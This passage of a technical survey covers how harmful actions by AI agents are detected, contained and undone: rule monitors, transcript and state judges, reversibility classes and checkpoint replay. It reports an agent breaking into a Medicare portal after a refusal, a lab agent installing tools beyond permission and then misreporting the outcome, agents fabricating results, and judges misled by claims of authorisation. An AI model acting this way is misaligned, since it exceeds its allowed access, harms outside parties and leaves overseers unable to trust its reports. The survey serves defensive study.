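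Methods for detecting harm differ mainly in the evidence they use. A fixed rule measures the state, and the acting agent can look at a list of its own changes. A second model can read the transcript or inspect the state the agent left behind.

### Fixed rules on the state

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a system in which language models write and run programs that process tables of data. After each program runs, a monitor applies fixed rules to the result without calling a model.

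In one task, the system had to average an index of geomagnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly measurements. The files had no header row, so the program read the first measurements as column names. It then joined the tables by matching rows that shared a value in a chosen column. With the wrong column names, the join produced a table 260 times too long. The program raised no error, because the result was still a valid table.

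The monitor detected the problem in a trial on 100 rows, where the share of empty cells in the column used for matching had risen by 45 percentage points. One rule warns when the share of empty cells rises by at least 20 points, and another when a table grows more than about fivefold. The system traced the fault to the join and rewrote the program to handle files without headers, and the next attempt passed.

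Such limits are hard to set. Khurana tuned them on 30 tasks, setting a warning for when a table loses 30% of its rows and a critical alert at 90%. A correct program can exceed both. For example, averaging hourly measurements by day would turn a year's 8,760 rows into 365, a loss of 96%. But a faulty join that only doubles the number of rows stays below the growth limit.

A rule written for the task can do better. In Khurana's system, a planning model specifies before each step whether the output should have fewer rows than the input, more, or the same number. "Fewer" would be right for the daily averages. But the rule will be wrong if the planning model misinterprets the task.

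Rules for detecting a particular kind of harm often depend on how the agent causes it. For example, a rule that looks for a stolen file in one location misses the same file under another name. Setia and colleagues tested four harmful tasks whose instructions didn't specify a target. The benchmark's own rules detected one of the four, while a language model that inspected the resulting state detected all four. They note that a full state comparison doesn't have this weakness, because it would reveal a new file anywhere in the part of the system it covers.

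None of these limits would flag the notification, since one extra row in a table is completely ordinary.

### Showing the agent what it changed

The agent that ran a command knows what the user asked for, so it may recognise an effect that doesn't fit the request. Zhong and colleagues tested this with their 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage. Claude Code on its own had avoided the damage in only one. The researchers then ran it with YoloFS, which listed each command's file changes and let the agent undo them. They didn't tell it to look for damage.

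Claude Code undid the damage in 8 of the 11 projects. In one of those 8, `make package` also deletes the source code, licence and README file. The agent saw the deletions in the list and returned to the previous snapshot at once. It then read through the build file and scripts to find the cause, which it had no reason to do before it saw the list.

The agent accepted the damage in the other three cases. In one, the user asked for a deployment, and the script copied the source code to a folder for the new release, then deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In the other two, commands overwrote settings files, and the agent thought the new contents were a reasonable result of an installation and a repair. YoloFS still had all these changes in staging, so the user could have rejected them.

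A more detailed list of changes wouldn't have helped in these three cases, because the agent had already seen the relevant ones. It lacked a fact about the user, such as whether they wanted to keep the original source code. An agent could ask about any deletion the user didn't mention in the request, but it would then interrupt them more often.

Going from one project to eight is a large improvement, but every project contained damage, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would undo a change that the user wanted. Most of the planted damage was also blatant. An agent that notices a missing source folder may still overlook one wrong value in a long file.

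### A second model that reads the transcript

A separate model can judge whether a change is harmful without also having to finish the task. In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on transcripts from four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, to label transcripts as safe or unsafe.

A transcript's label depends on what the agent tries to do. If the agent reads a malicious instruction on a web page and ignores it, the transcript is labeled safe. If it tries to send a password to the attacker, the transcript is labeled unsafe, even if the attempt fails. This is an advantage over checking the state, because a failed attempt may change nothing.

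The trained model was up to 16.5 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier model of this kind on transcripts from several agents. Accuracy here means agreement with labels based on the agent's behaviour, so the result is little evidence of how well the model judges effects that don't appear in the transcript, such as the notification about invoice 4711.

The transcript can also mislead a judge about effects it does mention. Setia and colleagues took two harmful tasks and wrote five versions of the request for each. The versions differed only in how they framed the task and what report the agent had to write, while the harmful command and the resulting state stayed the same. They ran each version of each task three times, for six runs per version.

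A fuller report from the agent made little difference to the transcript judge, which caught three of six harms when the agent reported briefly and four when it also confirmed that it had followed instructions. When the task also presented the action as authorised, the judge caught only one. A judge that inspected the state instead of the transcript caught all six in every version.

With so few runs, the drop from four to one is not statistically significant and could be chance. The agent also ran more of its own checks in the longer versions, so the framing wasn't the only change in the transcript. The judge's explanations still suggest that the framing had an effect. The judge missed 31 harms across the study's file and browser tasks, and in 27 of those cases it cited authorisation, the instructions or routine practice. The researchers counted these terms in the explanations but did not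 confirm that those reasons decided the verdicts.

A judge has to consider authorisation, because the same deletion may be sabotage or a requested cleanup. But a transcript contains claims of permission from people and programs that the judge can't identify. The judge could check those claims against a record that ties each approval to one exact action and is stored where the agent can't change it.

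### From a model's opinion to checks in code

The same difficulty arises when a model judges whether an agent's answer is true. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and made some of the tools fail. In 17.3% of 2,100 such runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact.

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of 32,000 when the correct figure was 48,750. The table was undamaged, so comparing it before and after the run would not reveal the error, but the report would mislead anyone who relied on it.

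The first monitor used a stronger model to judge whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no way to check the answer, so its verdicts were guesses based on how the transcript looked.

The researchers replaced this question with a series of narrower checks, mostly in ordinary code:

- **Values:** the program picks out the main values in the answer and rejects the answer if none of them appears in any tool output.
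- **Calculations:** before it rejects a total on those grounds, the program recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows that the agent retrieved. A correct total need not appear in any output.
- **Missing values:** if the answer contains nothing to check, the program asks the agent to state its result again.
- **The question:** a model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

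An agent can revise a rejected answer once and resubmit it, so a mistaken rejection does less harm. Kaynar and colleagues compared the new monitor with using no monitor and with a version that leaves out the model's check of the question.

| Result of the run | No monitor | Full monitor | Without the check of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Fabricated answer | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
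| Honest failure or no answer | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |

The improvement can't all be attributed to the checks in code, because the full monitor also has a model that advises the agent after a tool reports an error. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the monitor but gave fewer correct answers. The program sometimes misidentified the calculation a task required and rejected correct results.

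The monitor helped least with incomplete data, which caused the most fabrication. When a tool returned only part of its data, the full monitor reduced fabrication from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of these 324 runs, it never acted, because it acts only after an error and the tool had reported none. Even if it had acted, it would have found that 32,000 was the correct sum of the rows the agent received. Counting the rows in the original table would reveal the missing data, which comparing the answer with the transcript can't do.

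### A judge that inspects the resulting state

The judge that caught all the harms in the framing test was a language model with tools for reading the state but not changing it. It didn't see the transcript or the agent's final message. Setia and colleagues gave it a list of kinds of harm, and it worked out what each would look like in the environment and then searched for it. They compared it with a judge that used the same model and list but saw only the transcript.

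The table shows how many confirmed harms each judge caught. The last column counts a harm as caught if at least one of the two judges reported it.

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Transcript judge | State judge | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File tasks with shell access | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Browser tasks | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

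The difference is large in the browser because a click contains no description of its effect, while a shell command usually contains some. In one task, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with another. The transcript recorded an ordinary write to the browser's data, but the state judge could detect the wrong card.

However, the browser figure makes the state judge look better than it is, because the table leaves out the 26 of 75 browser episodes in which that judge reached no verdict. On OS-Harm, people labelled the harms by reading transcripts, which may favour the transcript judge.

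Some of the state judge's failures come from inspecting the state only at the end of the run. After one agent deleted documents, the judge couldn't distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have shown the difference. In another task, the agent installed a program to record keystrokes, but the program's effect had not yet appeared when the judge inspected the state. A later inspection might have detected it.

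The judges also raise false alarms. Among 86 harmless OS-Harm episodes, the transcript judge raised 6 and the state judge 14. Reporting harm whenever at least one judge did so produced 15. At that rate, 1,000 harmless episodes would produce about 170 false alarms, too many for people to investigate carefully in everyday use. Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of tests to find kinds of damage that the fixed rules miss. Developers can then write rules for them that take little compute to run.

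The researchers tried giving one judge both the transcript and access to the state. On 150 OS-Harm episodes, this judge caught 69% of the harms, fewer than the two separate judges caught between them. It also investigated less, making an average of 12.6 tool calls per episode, compared with 24.1 for the judge without a transcript. A model that already has an account of events apparently does less to verify it. The researchers recommend keeping the verdicts separate and sending disagreements to a person.

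### Harm outside the local state

In the same study, the transcript judge caught ten harms that the state judge missed. Eight came from OS-Harm episodes in which the agent obeyed a harmful instruction without changing the computer, so no search of the computer could have revealed the harm. In three of these eight, an attacker had hidden the instruction in material that the agent read.

Snapshots can also miss a leaked key or an email to the wrong person. A detector without a record of the agent's requests or connections should report the result as inconclusive, because an unchanged disk is no evidence that the run was harmless.

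### Sequences of allowed actions

Feng and colleagues point out that actions that each look reasonable can add up to harm. Suppose a company lets an agent pay up to 5,000 without a second approver, and the agent pays one vendor 4,000 three times in a day. Each payment matches its own approval, so EffectMatch would flag none of them, but the total of 12,000 is well above what the company wanted one approver to allow.

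A rule that checks the total paid to each vendor per day would catch this, even if the agent made the payments in separate sessions. A model reading the transcript of just one session would see only one payment.

Gradual damage can go undetected if a rule compares a table only with its condition before the latest step. A 30% limit on lost rows, for example, would allow each step to remove 25% of the remaining rows, leaving less than a quarter of the original rows after five steps. Also comparing each result with the original table would reveal the loss by the second step, when 44% of the rows are gone.

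The order of actions also matters. An agent may have permission to read customer records and to post on a public website, but posting right after reading the records deserves a closer look. To detect this, a monitor has to keep a record of what the agent has read. The longer it keeps that record, the more harmless combinations it will also flag.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to the Australian parliament, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It turned to the Medicare portal after failing to obtain non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI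 took nearly two months to record the incident and almost another month to report it.

OpenAI later described the access in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted data.

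| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4 to 5 a.m. | The agent gains access to the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms that the security flaw exists |

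The agent gained access while it was still 18 June in the United States, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese used that date when he announced the breach in New York. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* reports that Services Australia notified the government's cyber security centre on 15 September. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay. He also said the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

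Comparing snapshots of OpenAI's machines would probably not have revealed the access, because the harm was on someone else's server. Snapshots of that server could have revealed the test file if the agent had left it there, but not which files the agent had read. The agent's requests were better evidence. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so records from June had presumably been available for weeks before anyone recognised what they contained.

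The order of events could also have raised an alarm. A refused request is ordinary on its own, and so is a query to a public statistics portal. But a monitor has good reason to stop an agent that fails to get restricted data from one agency and then sends unusual instructions to another agency's server. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail that it had identified activity involving several Australian government websites and services as its models tried to look up answers.

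The delay caused practical problems even if the agent never saw a patient's record. Services Australia could still confirm the flaw on 15 September, so other intruders could probably have used it throughout the three months. The agency also couldn't begin its investigation until about 12 weeks after the breach.

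## Stopping dependent work and undoing the change

When a monitor finds a suspicious change, the first job is containment, which means stopping the change from spreading while people work out what happened. Repair comes later because an agent that is still running can make new changes during the repair, and the repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong.

### What to stop and what to keep

How much to stop depends on the suspected cause. For the unapproved notification about invoice 4711, holding back reconciliation is enough. Much more has to stop if an attacker may control the agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical attack that lies dormant in an agent system until something triggers it. It recommends starting by revoking the credentials (passwords and digital keys) of the agent and any automation around it. Responders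 also block outgoing connections, make shared storage read-only and isolate the affected machines. They can do all this before finding the source of the attack. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also recommends freezing queues of waiting tasks.

After the agent's process ends, a script it scheduled to run every hour keeps running, and sub-agents, to which the agent has passed parts of its task, keep their own credentials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, therefore requires that revoking a credential also cancel every credential derived from it. Where a full stop would cause a large loss, the proposal narrows the agent's permissions instead, so an accounting agent might still read invoices but no longer change them. *Beyond Zero* (2026), which covers company security, also describes containment as removing some or all of an actor's access.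 In some cases only the security team can restore it, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

The agent shouldn't control or be able to alter its own stop switch, and a stop command needs a check on who is issuing it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and give him its administrator privileges.

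Responders should save the evidence before they repair anything. An agent's behaviour can come from its startup instructions, plugins, tool descriptions or stored memories as well as from the model, so *Compositional Threat Analysis* recommends recording digests of all of these and preserving logs kept outside the agent's system. *SoK* adds the conversation history, the documents the agent retrieved and a snapshot of its sandbox. Restoring the machine first may erase the file that contained the malicious instruction. Backups need protection too, because an attack may target them. Ordinary agents should have no access to the accounts that manage backups, and at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration.

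### The saved decision in EffectMatch

Suppose EffectMatch rejects the update to invoice 4711 and the program that ran it exits. An hour later, another program starts up to reconcile the accounts. If the rejection was stored only in the first program's memory, nothing would stop the second from reconciling them.

EffectMatch saves every decision in a permanent record. Schedulers and other programs that start dependent work must read this record first. They can proceed only if it shows an exact match, so a missing record also blocks them.

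Zhang and colleagues tested this on 18 business tasks from shopping, customer support and travel. They ran each task five times under each of six conditions, for a total of 540 executions. In five of the conditions, they stopped the program at a chosen point. After each execution, two new processes read the saved data and the decision record, which gave 1,080 continuation checks.

| Condition (90 executions each) | Correct results saved | Decisions saved | Dependent work allowed |
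|---|---|---|---|
| Program finishes normally | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Program stops before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program stops after saving the result but before saving the decision | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Program stops after saving the decision | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| First write omitted, program stops before saving the result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First write omitted, program stops after saving the decision | 35 | 90 | 35 |

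When the program stopped between saving the result and saving the decision, all 90 results were correct, but dependent work stayed blocked every time. The new processes could only read existing decisions and did not reconstruct missing ones. In a company, someone would have to compare the data with the approval before work could continue. That extra work is reasonable if such crashes are rare, and they may be, since the gap between the two saves is probably short. A designer might also remove the gap by saving both in one database transaction, so that a crash loses both or neither.

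Omitting the first write did not change the final result in 35 executions, and EffectMatch allowed those to continue. In the other 55, the final result was wrong, so EffectMatch recorded a rejection.

The test used a recorded acknowledgement to represent dependent work. It showed that the record survives a crash and that new processes follow it, but a scheduler that never reads the record could still start the work.

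In another 80 cases, the researchers arranged tasks in chains and branches and disrupted them in four ways. When a task failed partway through, EffectMatch kept the results of the completed tasks before it and blocked everything that relied on the failed one.

Blocking can't help with work that has already run. If reconciliation has used a wrong invoice status, correcting the invoice leaves the reconciliation wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes blocking an event, repairing the damaged object and repairing everything derived from that object. An agent's memory makes this last repair harder. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it. The paper surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and calls rollback the rarest capability.

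### Five classes of reversibility

Whether anyone can undo a change depends on the action and on what people prepared beforehand. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading rows from a database | Act without asking |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a complete saved copy | Saving a new version in a private Git project | Act, then tell the user |
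| R2, compensable | A further action with a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table, which the agent can delete again | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing someone's access rights | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery is possible | Sending a message to an outsider | Never act without explicit approval |

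An action belongs in R1 only if someone recorded the whole earlier state, the agent already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. Compensation is weaker than restoration because it offsets an effect with a new action and may leave something behind. For example, deleting a new table in SQLite, a small database program, can leave an empty internal table.

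If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. An action the system doesn't recognise counts as R4. The classes don't measure severity. For example, a payment the company can recover may still leave it short of cash for a week.

Assigning the classes reliably is difficult. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of 148 rated tools, 75 kept their draft class and 67 moved to a less reversible one. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and only one kept that label, which is worrying because R1 is the class that lets an agent change something without asking.

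### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. They compared a simple rule that requires approval before any write with a guard that also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has read data, the guard classifies any action that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

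In 29 runs, an attack succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. The simple rule would have required approval before 18 of these actions, and the guard before all 29. The guard would have covered the other 11 only because it treats a web page visit as a possible leak. Some visits can leak data, because the requested address can contain it.

Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have triggered 1,904 approval requests and the simple rule 1,895, a large burden in both cases. Of the 770 harmless runs that had completed their tasks, only 119 would have finished under the guard without an approval request. The replay also can't show how much harm the guard would prevent, because nobody answered the requests and the agents never reacted to a refusal.

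### Restoring without erasing later work

The recovery experiments exposed a problem that the classes alone don't solve, because someone may have done useful work after the agent's mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after a colleague had also edited it. Each method's result was the same across all four test files.

| What the colleague did | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
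|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | File restored | File restored | File restored |
| Edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Stopped without restoring | Only the agent's edit removed |
| Edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Stopped without restoring | Stopped without restoring |

The same thing happened in SQLite. An agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and deleting the table also erased the row. The database then matched its original state, so comparing it with the first snapshot would have shown a perfect recovery. In Git, a colleague saved a version after the agent's, and going back one version removed the colleague's version and left the agent's in place.

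A status condition like the one that guarded the original database update can also guard its reversal. For invoice 4711, `UPDATE invoices SET status = 'pending' WHERE id = 4711 AND status = 'paid'` changes nothing if someone has since marked the invoice as cancelled. In the researchers' tests, updates of this kind restored the old value when nobody else had changed the row, and otherwise kept the later value. But if a colleague has since confirmed that the invoice is paid, the status is still "paid" and the command overwrites a correct value.

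Recovery can also depend on details that aren't clear from an action's name. In the researchers' tests, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three browsers.

These were small tests on made-up files, and none of the later edits happened during the recovery. The tests refute the claim that a working undo command makes an action safe, but they can't show how often recovery fails in practice.

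### An approval that nobody gave

Khurdi distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage, one of which is an effect that the agent's tools can't undo, such as a deletion or a message sent outside. In 9 of the 12 runs in which one model did damage on a particular task, it deleted a record it should not have touched, and no tool could reverse the deletion.

In the other kind, the agent bypasses an authorization. One of Khurdi's tasks requires a review board to approve a change to a computer system before it goes ahead. If the agent moves the request to the next stage without approval, the tool can easily set the field back, but doing so doesn't supply the missing approval.

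The field should usually be restored to its earlier value anyway, so that nobody relies on the changed one. Someone also needs to tell the board and find out whether any work started while the change was in place. A recovery program that checks only the field would report success and could leave the board unaware that an agent had bypassed it.

### Choosing between rollback, compensation and escalation

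The following procedure puts the safest options first:

1. **Establish what happened.** If a reply got lost or the evidence conflicts, query the affected system and change nothing until the answer is clear.
2. **Discard the change if it is still provisional.** This applies to an open database transaction or to files that YoloFS holds in staging.
3. **Restore a snapshot if the change meets the three conditions for R1.** Restore only the affected objects, and merge or stop if someone has changed them since.
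4. **Compensate if a known action offsets the effect at an acceptable cost.** In EffectMatch, a compensation or retry counts as a new action and needs its own approval.
5. **Otherwise, leave the state alone and escalate.** Give the evidence to someone with the authority to decide.

If the agent bypassed an authorization, escalation is necessary even when restoration succeeds.

Suppose an agent deletes a report while tidying a folder. If the deletion is still in staging, the user discards it. If the deletion is permanent but a snapshot contains the report, the user restores that one file, because restoring the whole folder could erase a colleague's edits to other files. If someone has since created a new report under the same name, the user should restore the old one under a different name so its owner can choose between them. If no copy exists, it is best to stop writing to the disk and call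 a specialist, since deleted data is sometimes recoverable until something overwrites it.

A duplicate payment needs different treatment. Suppose the agent pays invoice 4711 twice because the bank's first reply got lost. The accounts clerk should first confirm with the bank that both payments went through. Restoring the company's database to its state before the second payment would make matters worse by deleting the record of a real payment. If the payment provider lets the company reverse the duplicate for a known fee, the payment is compensable (R2). If the company has to ask the vendor to return the money, the payment is closer to R3. Either way, the records should show two payments and a refund.

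A sent email leaves the fewest options for undoing the change. If the mail system is still holding the message, the user can discard it. Once an outsider has received it, restoring a snapshot can't recall it, and deleting the copy in the sent folder only removes evidence. The company can then only limit the consequences. If the email contained a password, changing the password makes the leaked one useless. If it contained a confidential slide deck, the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't verify that they did. A correction is another outgoing message, so a person should approve it before the agent sends it. Leaked personal data may also create a legal duty to notify someone, which is a reason to escalate early.

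### Why restoring an agent can repeat its actions

Many agent runtimes save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the agent's progress, including its transcript. After a crash, the runtime restores the latest checkpoint and the agent continues from there. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo changes the agent made in outside services, such as a bank or a mail server.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The runtime restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The restored transcript has no record of the transfer, so the agent makes it again and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

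Banks and other services often recognise a repeated request by its unique reference and ignore it. This works for ordinary programs that resend exactly the same request. A language model rewrites the request each time and may give it a new reference, in which case the bank treats it as a new transfer.

The researchers tested this with Claude Code's checkpoints, a Qwen model and a simulated bank. All 10 trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, compared with none of 10 without a restore. The trials are few, and the researchers placed each checkpoint just before the transfer, where a restore does the most damage. But they also found user reports of repeated or leftover effects for all 12 runtimes and coding tools they surveyed, including one of an agent sending its emails twice.

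Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can also erase the information needed to clean up. Suppose an agent obtains an access key from a service, and the runtime then restores a checkpoint from before the request. The agent requests a key again and receives a second one. The first key still works, but the agent's state no longer contains the identifier needed to cancel it. *Safe to Resume?* calls this an unrecorded external effect and reports finding no general mechanism that ties external effects to an agent's checkpoints.

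Developers can reduce the risk that an agent will repeat particular actions when it resumes after a crash. LangChain's *Durable execution* page advises users of its LangGraph runtime to put actions on outside systems in separately recorded tasks. When the agent resumes, the runtime retrieves the saved result instead of repeating the action. A payment could still be repeated if the crash comes after the bank accepts it but before the runtime saves the result.

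AWS lets developers choose what happens in that gap. By default, its software for long-running programs repeats an interrupted step. This suits reads, and requests that the service can recognise as duplicates. For card charges and text messages, AWS recommends running the step at most once. The customer then isn't charged twice but may not be charged at all, so someone still has to find out what happened.

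A more general remedy is for an ordinary program to create the reference once and store it outside the checkpoint. The identifier that EffectMatch's gateway attaches to each request serves the same purpose.

### Whether a saved state is fit to continue from

A perfectly restored checkpoint can still be the wrong place to resume. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, describe an agent editing a document. Checkpoint A contains an approved version. The agent then saves an experimental edit as checkpoint B, which fails a required check, and later a tool call fails. Restoring the newest checkpoint would bring back the failed edit in B, while starting over would repeat the approved work in A.

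Zhang and Liu distinguish the newest saved state from the newest one that current evidence still supports. The agent may continue from a saved state only if the evidence supports that state and the rules allow the chosen way of continuing from it, such as a retry. If no combination of saved state and way of continuing meets both conditions, the agent has to stop or hand the task to a person.

Checkpoints save work. In a scripted test where the agent failed at its eighth step, starting over took eight extra actions, while restoring the last good checkpoint took one.

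It is harder to tell from the final result whether a rule chose the right checkpoint. The researchers had a model produce 20 document versions that each broke a requirement, such as keeping a particular phrase. They saved each version as checkpoint B, following an approved checkpoint A. A rule that restores the newest checkpoint chose B all 20 times, and a rule that restores the newest approved checkpoint chose A all 20 times. A model then repaired each restored document, and all 40 final documents passed the check.

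The choice can matter even if the final document is correct, because the final check only covered the requirement that B had broken, and the repair only had to restore it. If B had also contained a wrong figure that nobody checked, the error could have survived the repair.

The researchers also tested the decision to stop, using 18 cases in groups of three that started from identical data. In one case from each group, the approval was still valid and the agent had to continue. In another, the approval had expired, leaving no state to continue from. In the third, the saved state was fine, but the agent wasn't allowed to continue because an earlier action might already have changed something outside. The program made the required decision in all 36 runs. This is expected when the researchers supply both the facts and the rules, and the test doesn't show that a program could establish those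 facts on its own.

The case with the unresolved outside action matches the lost reply about invoice 4711. Even if a checkpoint from before the payment is complete, approved and undamaged, the agent shouldn't resume from it and pay until the bank has confirmed whether the first payment went through.

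## Reviewing whether the recovery worked

A repair can leave much of the damage in place without anyone noticing. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a case from a research lab at the University of Cincinnati, where six AI agents helped with daily work. The main agent recommended installing a command-line tool, and a second agent, which reviewed the others' work, told it to stand down. Six hours later, the head of the lab forwarded the main agent a social media thread about the tool for discussion.

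While they were talking, the head of the lab said "continué", meaning "keep talking", and the main agent took it as permission to install the tool. Within about ten minutes, the agent had added 107 skills (folders of instructions that an agent can load for particular tasks), installed a package for the whole machine and tried to run a command as administrator, which failed because it lacked permission. The head of the lab then noticed and stopped the agent.

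### What the first repair missed

About 18 hours after the lab head forwarded the thread, the reviewing agent found the machine-wide package during a routine check and removed it. It also sent the main agent a formal correction. A full review on the third day found the rest of the damage.

| Component | Before | After the agent stopped | After the first repair | After the full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
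| Skill folders | 17 | 124 | 124 | 17 |
| Index of skills | 17 original entries | 107 new entries, no original ones | 107 new entries, no original ones | 17 original entries |
| Machine-wide package | Absent | Installed | Absent | Absent |

The first check covered installed packages but not the skill folders or the index. For about two more days, the agents' software could have loaded any of the 107 new skills, and the index listed none of the lab's own skills.

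If the snapshots covered the folders and the index, comparing one from before the installation with one from after the first repair would have revealed both problems by listing 107 extra folders, 107 extra index entries and 17 missing ones. A snapshot of only the project folder would have shown the skills and the index but missed the machine-wide package.

Even after a perfect repair, the comparison would have shown differences, because the lab had added a written rule against unapproved system changes and its members had presumably kept working for three days. A reviewer therefore has to explain each remaining difference rather than require that there be none.

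The main agent's account would have been unreliable. It told the reviewing agent that the installation had failed because a required program was missing. The last step had failed for that reason, but the 107 skills and the package were already on the machine. When the head of the lab later questioned it in detail, the agent described its actions as a violation of its instructions.

This is a single incident in a lab that gave its agent unrestricted access to the command line. Cuadros also built the system and took part in the events. The states in the table come from logs and file comparisons, so they are more reliable than the explanations of the agent's behaviour.

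### Which repairs people prefer

A state comparison can show what damage remains, but not which repair would be best. After the malicious software update, for example, an agent could quickly disconnect the machine or spend hours wiping and reinstalling it. Li and colleagues studied how people choose between such plans.

They used language models to write scenarios in which an agent had done harm, along with possible recovery plans. Twenty people with programming skills compared pairs of plans and explained their choices. From these explanations, the researchers derived eight dimensions:

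- comprehensiveness
- focus on the main problem
- likelihood of success
- speed
- long-term prevention
- avoidance of new harm
- communication with the people affected
- respect for the user's choices

Another 230 people then rated pairs of plans from one to five on all eight dimensions and chose the plan they would want the agent to carry out. This produced 1,130 pairwise judgments.

People preferred fast, targeted repairs. With the other ratings held equal, each extra point for speed raised a plan's odds of being chosen by about 29%, each extra point for focus raised them by about 28%, and each extra point for comprehensiveness lowered them by about 27%. The other five dimensions had no clear effect overall, although some mattered more in particular settings, such as communication and respect for the user's choices in scenarios about mental health support.

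The lab's first repair was fairly narrow too, and it missed most of the damage. The people in the study judged written plans and never saw whether the plans worked, so their preferences are no evidence that a narrow repair is enough. A sensible compromise is to change as little as possible during the repair, then check the result as thoroughly as possible.

People also disagreed a lot. For the 130 pairs that two people judged independently, Cohen's kappa was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each rater picked either plan about half the time, they would have agreed on roughly 58 pairs in 100.

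Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values. Hurried reading of long, invented scenarios could also explain some of it. Either way, an agent can't rely on a general idea of what people want, so a company should decide its own priorities before an incident.

### Choosing a recovery plan in BackBench

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a benchmark of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost access, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security. Each situation appears once with a limit of 15 steps and once with 50, because the best repair may depend on how much time there is.

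In one task, the agent has posted a file with sensitive employee information in a public chat channel instead of a private one. In one recovery the researchers show, the agent deletes the message, checks who can still open the file, posts it in the right channel and explains the mistake. Deleting the message doesn't show whether anyone had already read it.

The researchers tested three versions of an agent that used Claude Sonnet 4.5. The base version started work immediately, while the other two first generated ten recovery plans and selected one. In the rubric-based version, GPT-4.1 compared the plans using the eight dimensions. In the third version, a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgments scored the plans.

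People watched videos of two recoveries from the same harm and chose the better one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to predict how often one player will beat another from the gap between their ratings. The version with the trained model scored 120 points above the base agent, so people would prefer its recovery about 67% of the time. It scored 45 points above the rubric-based version, so people would prefer its recovery over that version's about 56% of the time.

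The advantage over the base agent is fairly convincing, but the 45-point gap is not, because it is within the margin of error and the two leading versions swapped places when a language model judged the recoveries instead of people. The results support generating several plans and choosing among them, whichever selection method is used.

A higher rating also doesn't show that the repair worked, since the better of two recoveries may still leave damage behind. Even after watching the video, raters couldn't always tell. One wrote of an agent that was supposed to remove a tweet, "I'm not sure if it actually did delete it". Checking the account afterwards would have shown whether the tweet was gone.

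BackBench also doesn't test detection, the step that went wrong in the lab. Each agent starts with a description of the harm, but in practice someone has to notice the harm first.

### Whether agents repair their own errors unprompted

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, tested agents that received no such warning. These agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers' method, called RETRACE, works as follows:

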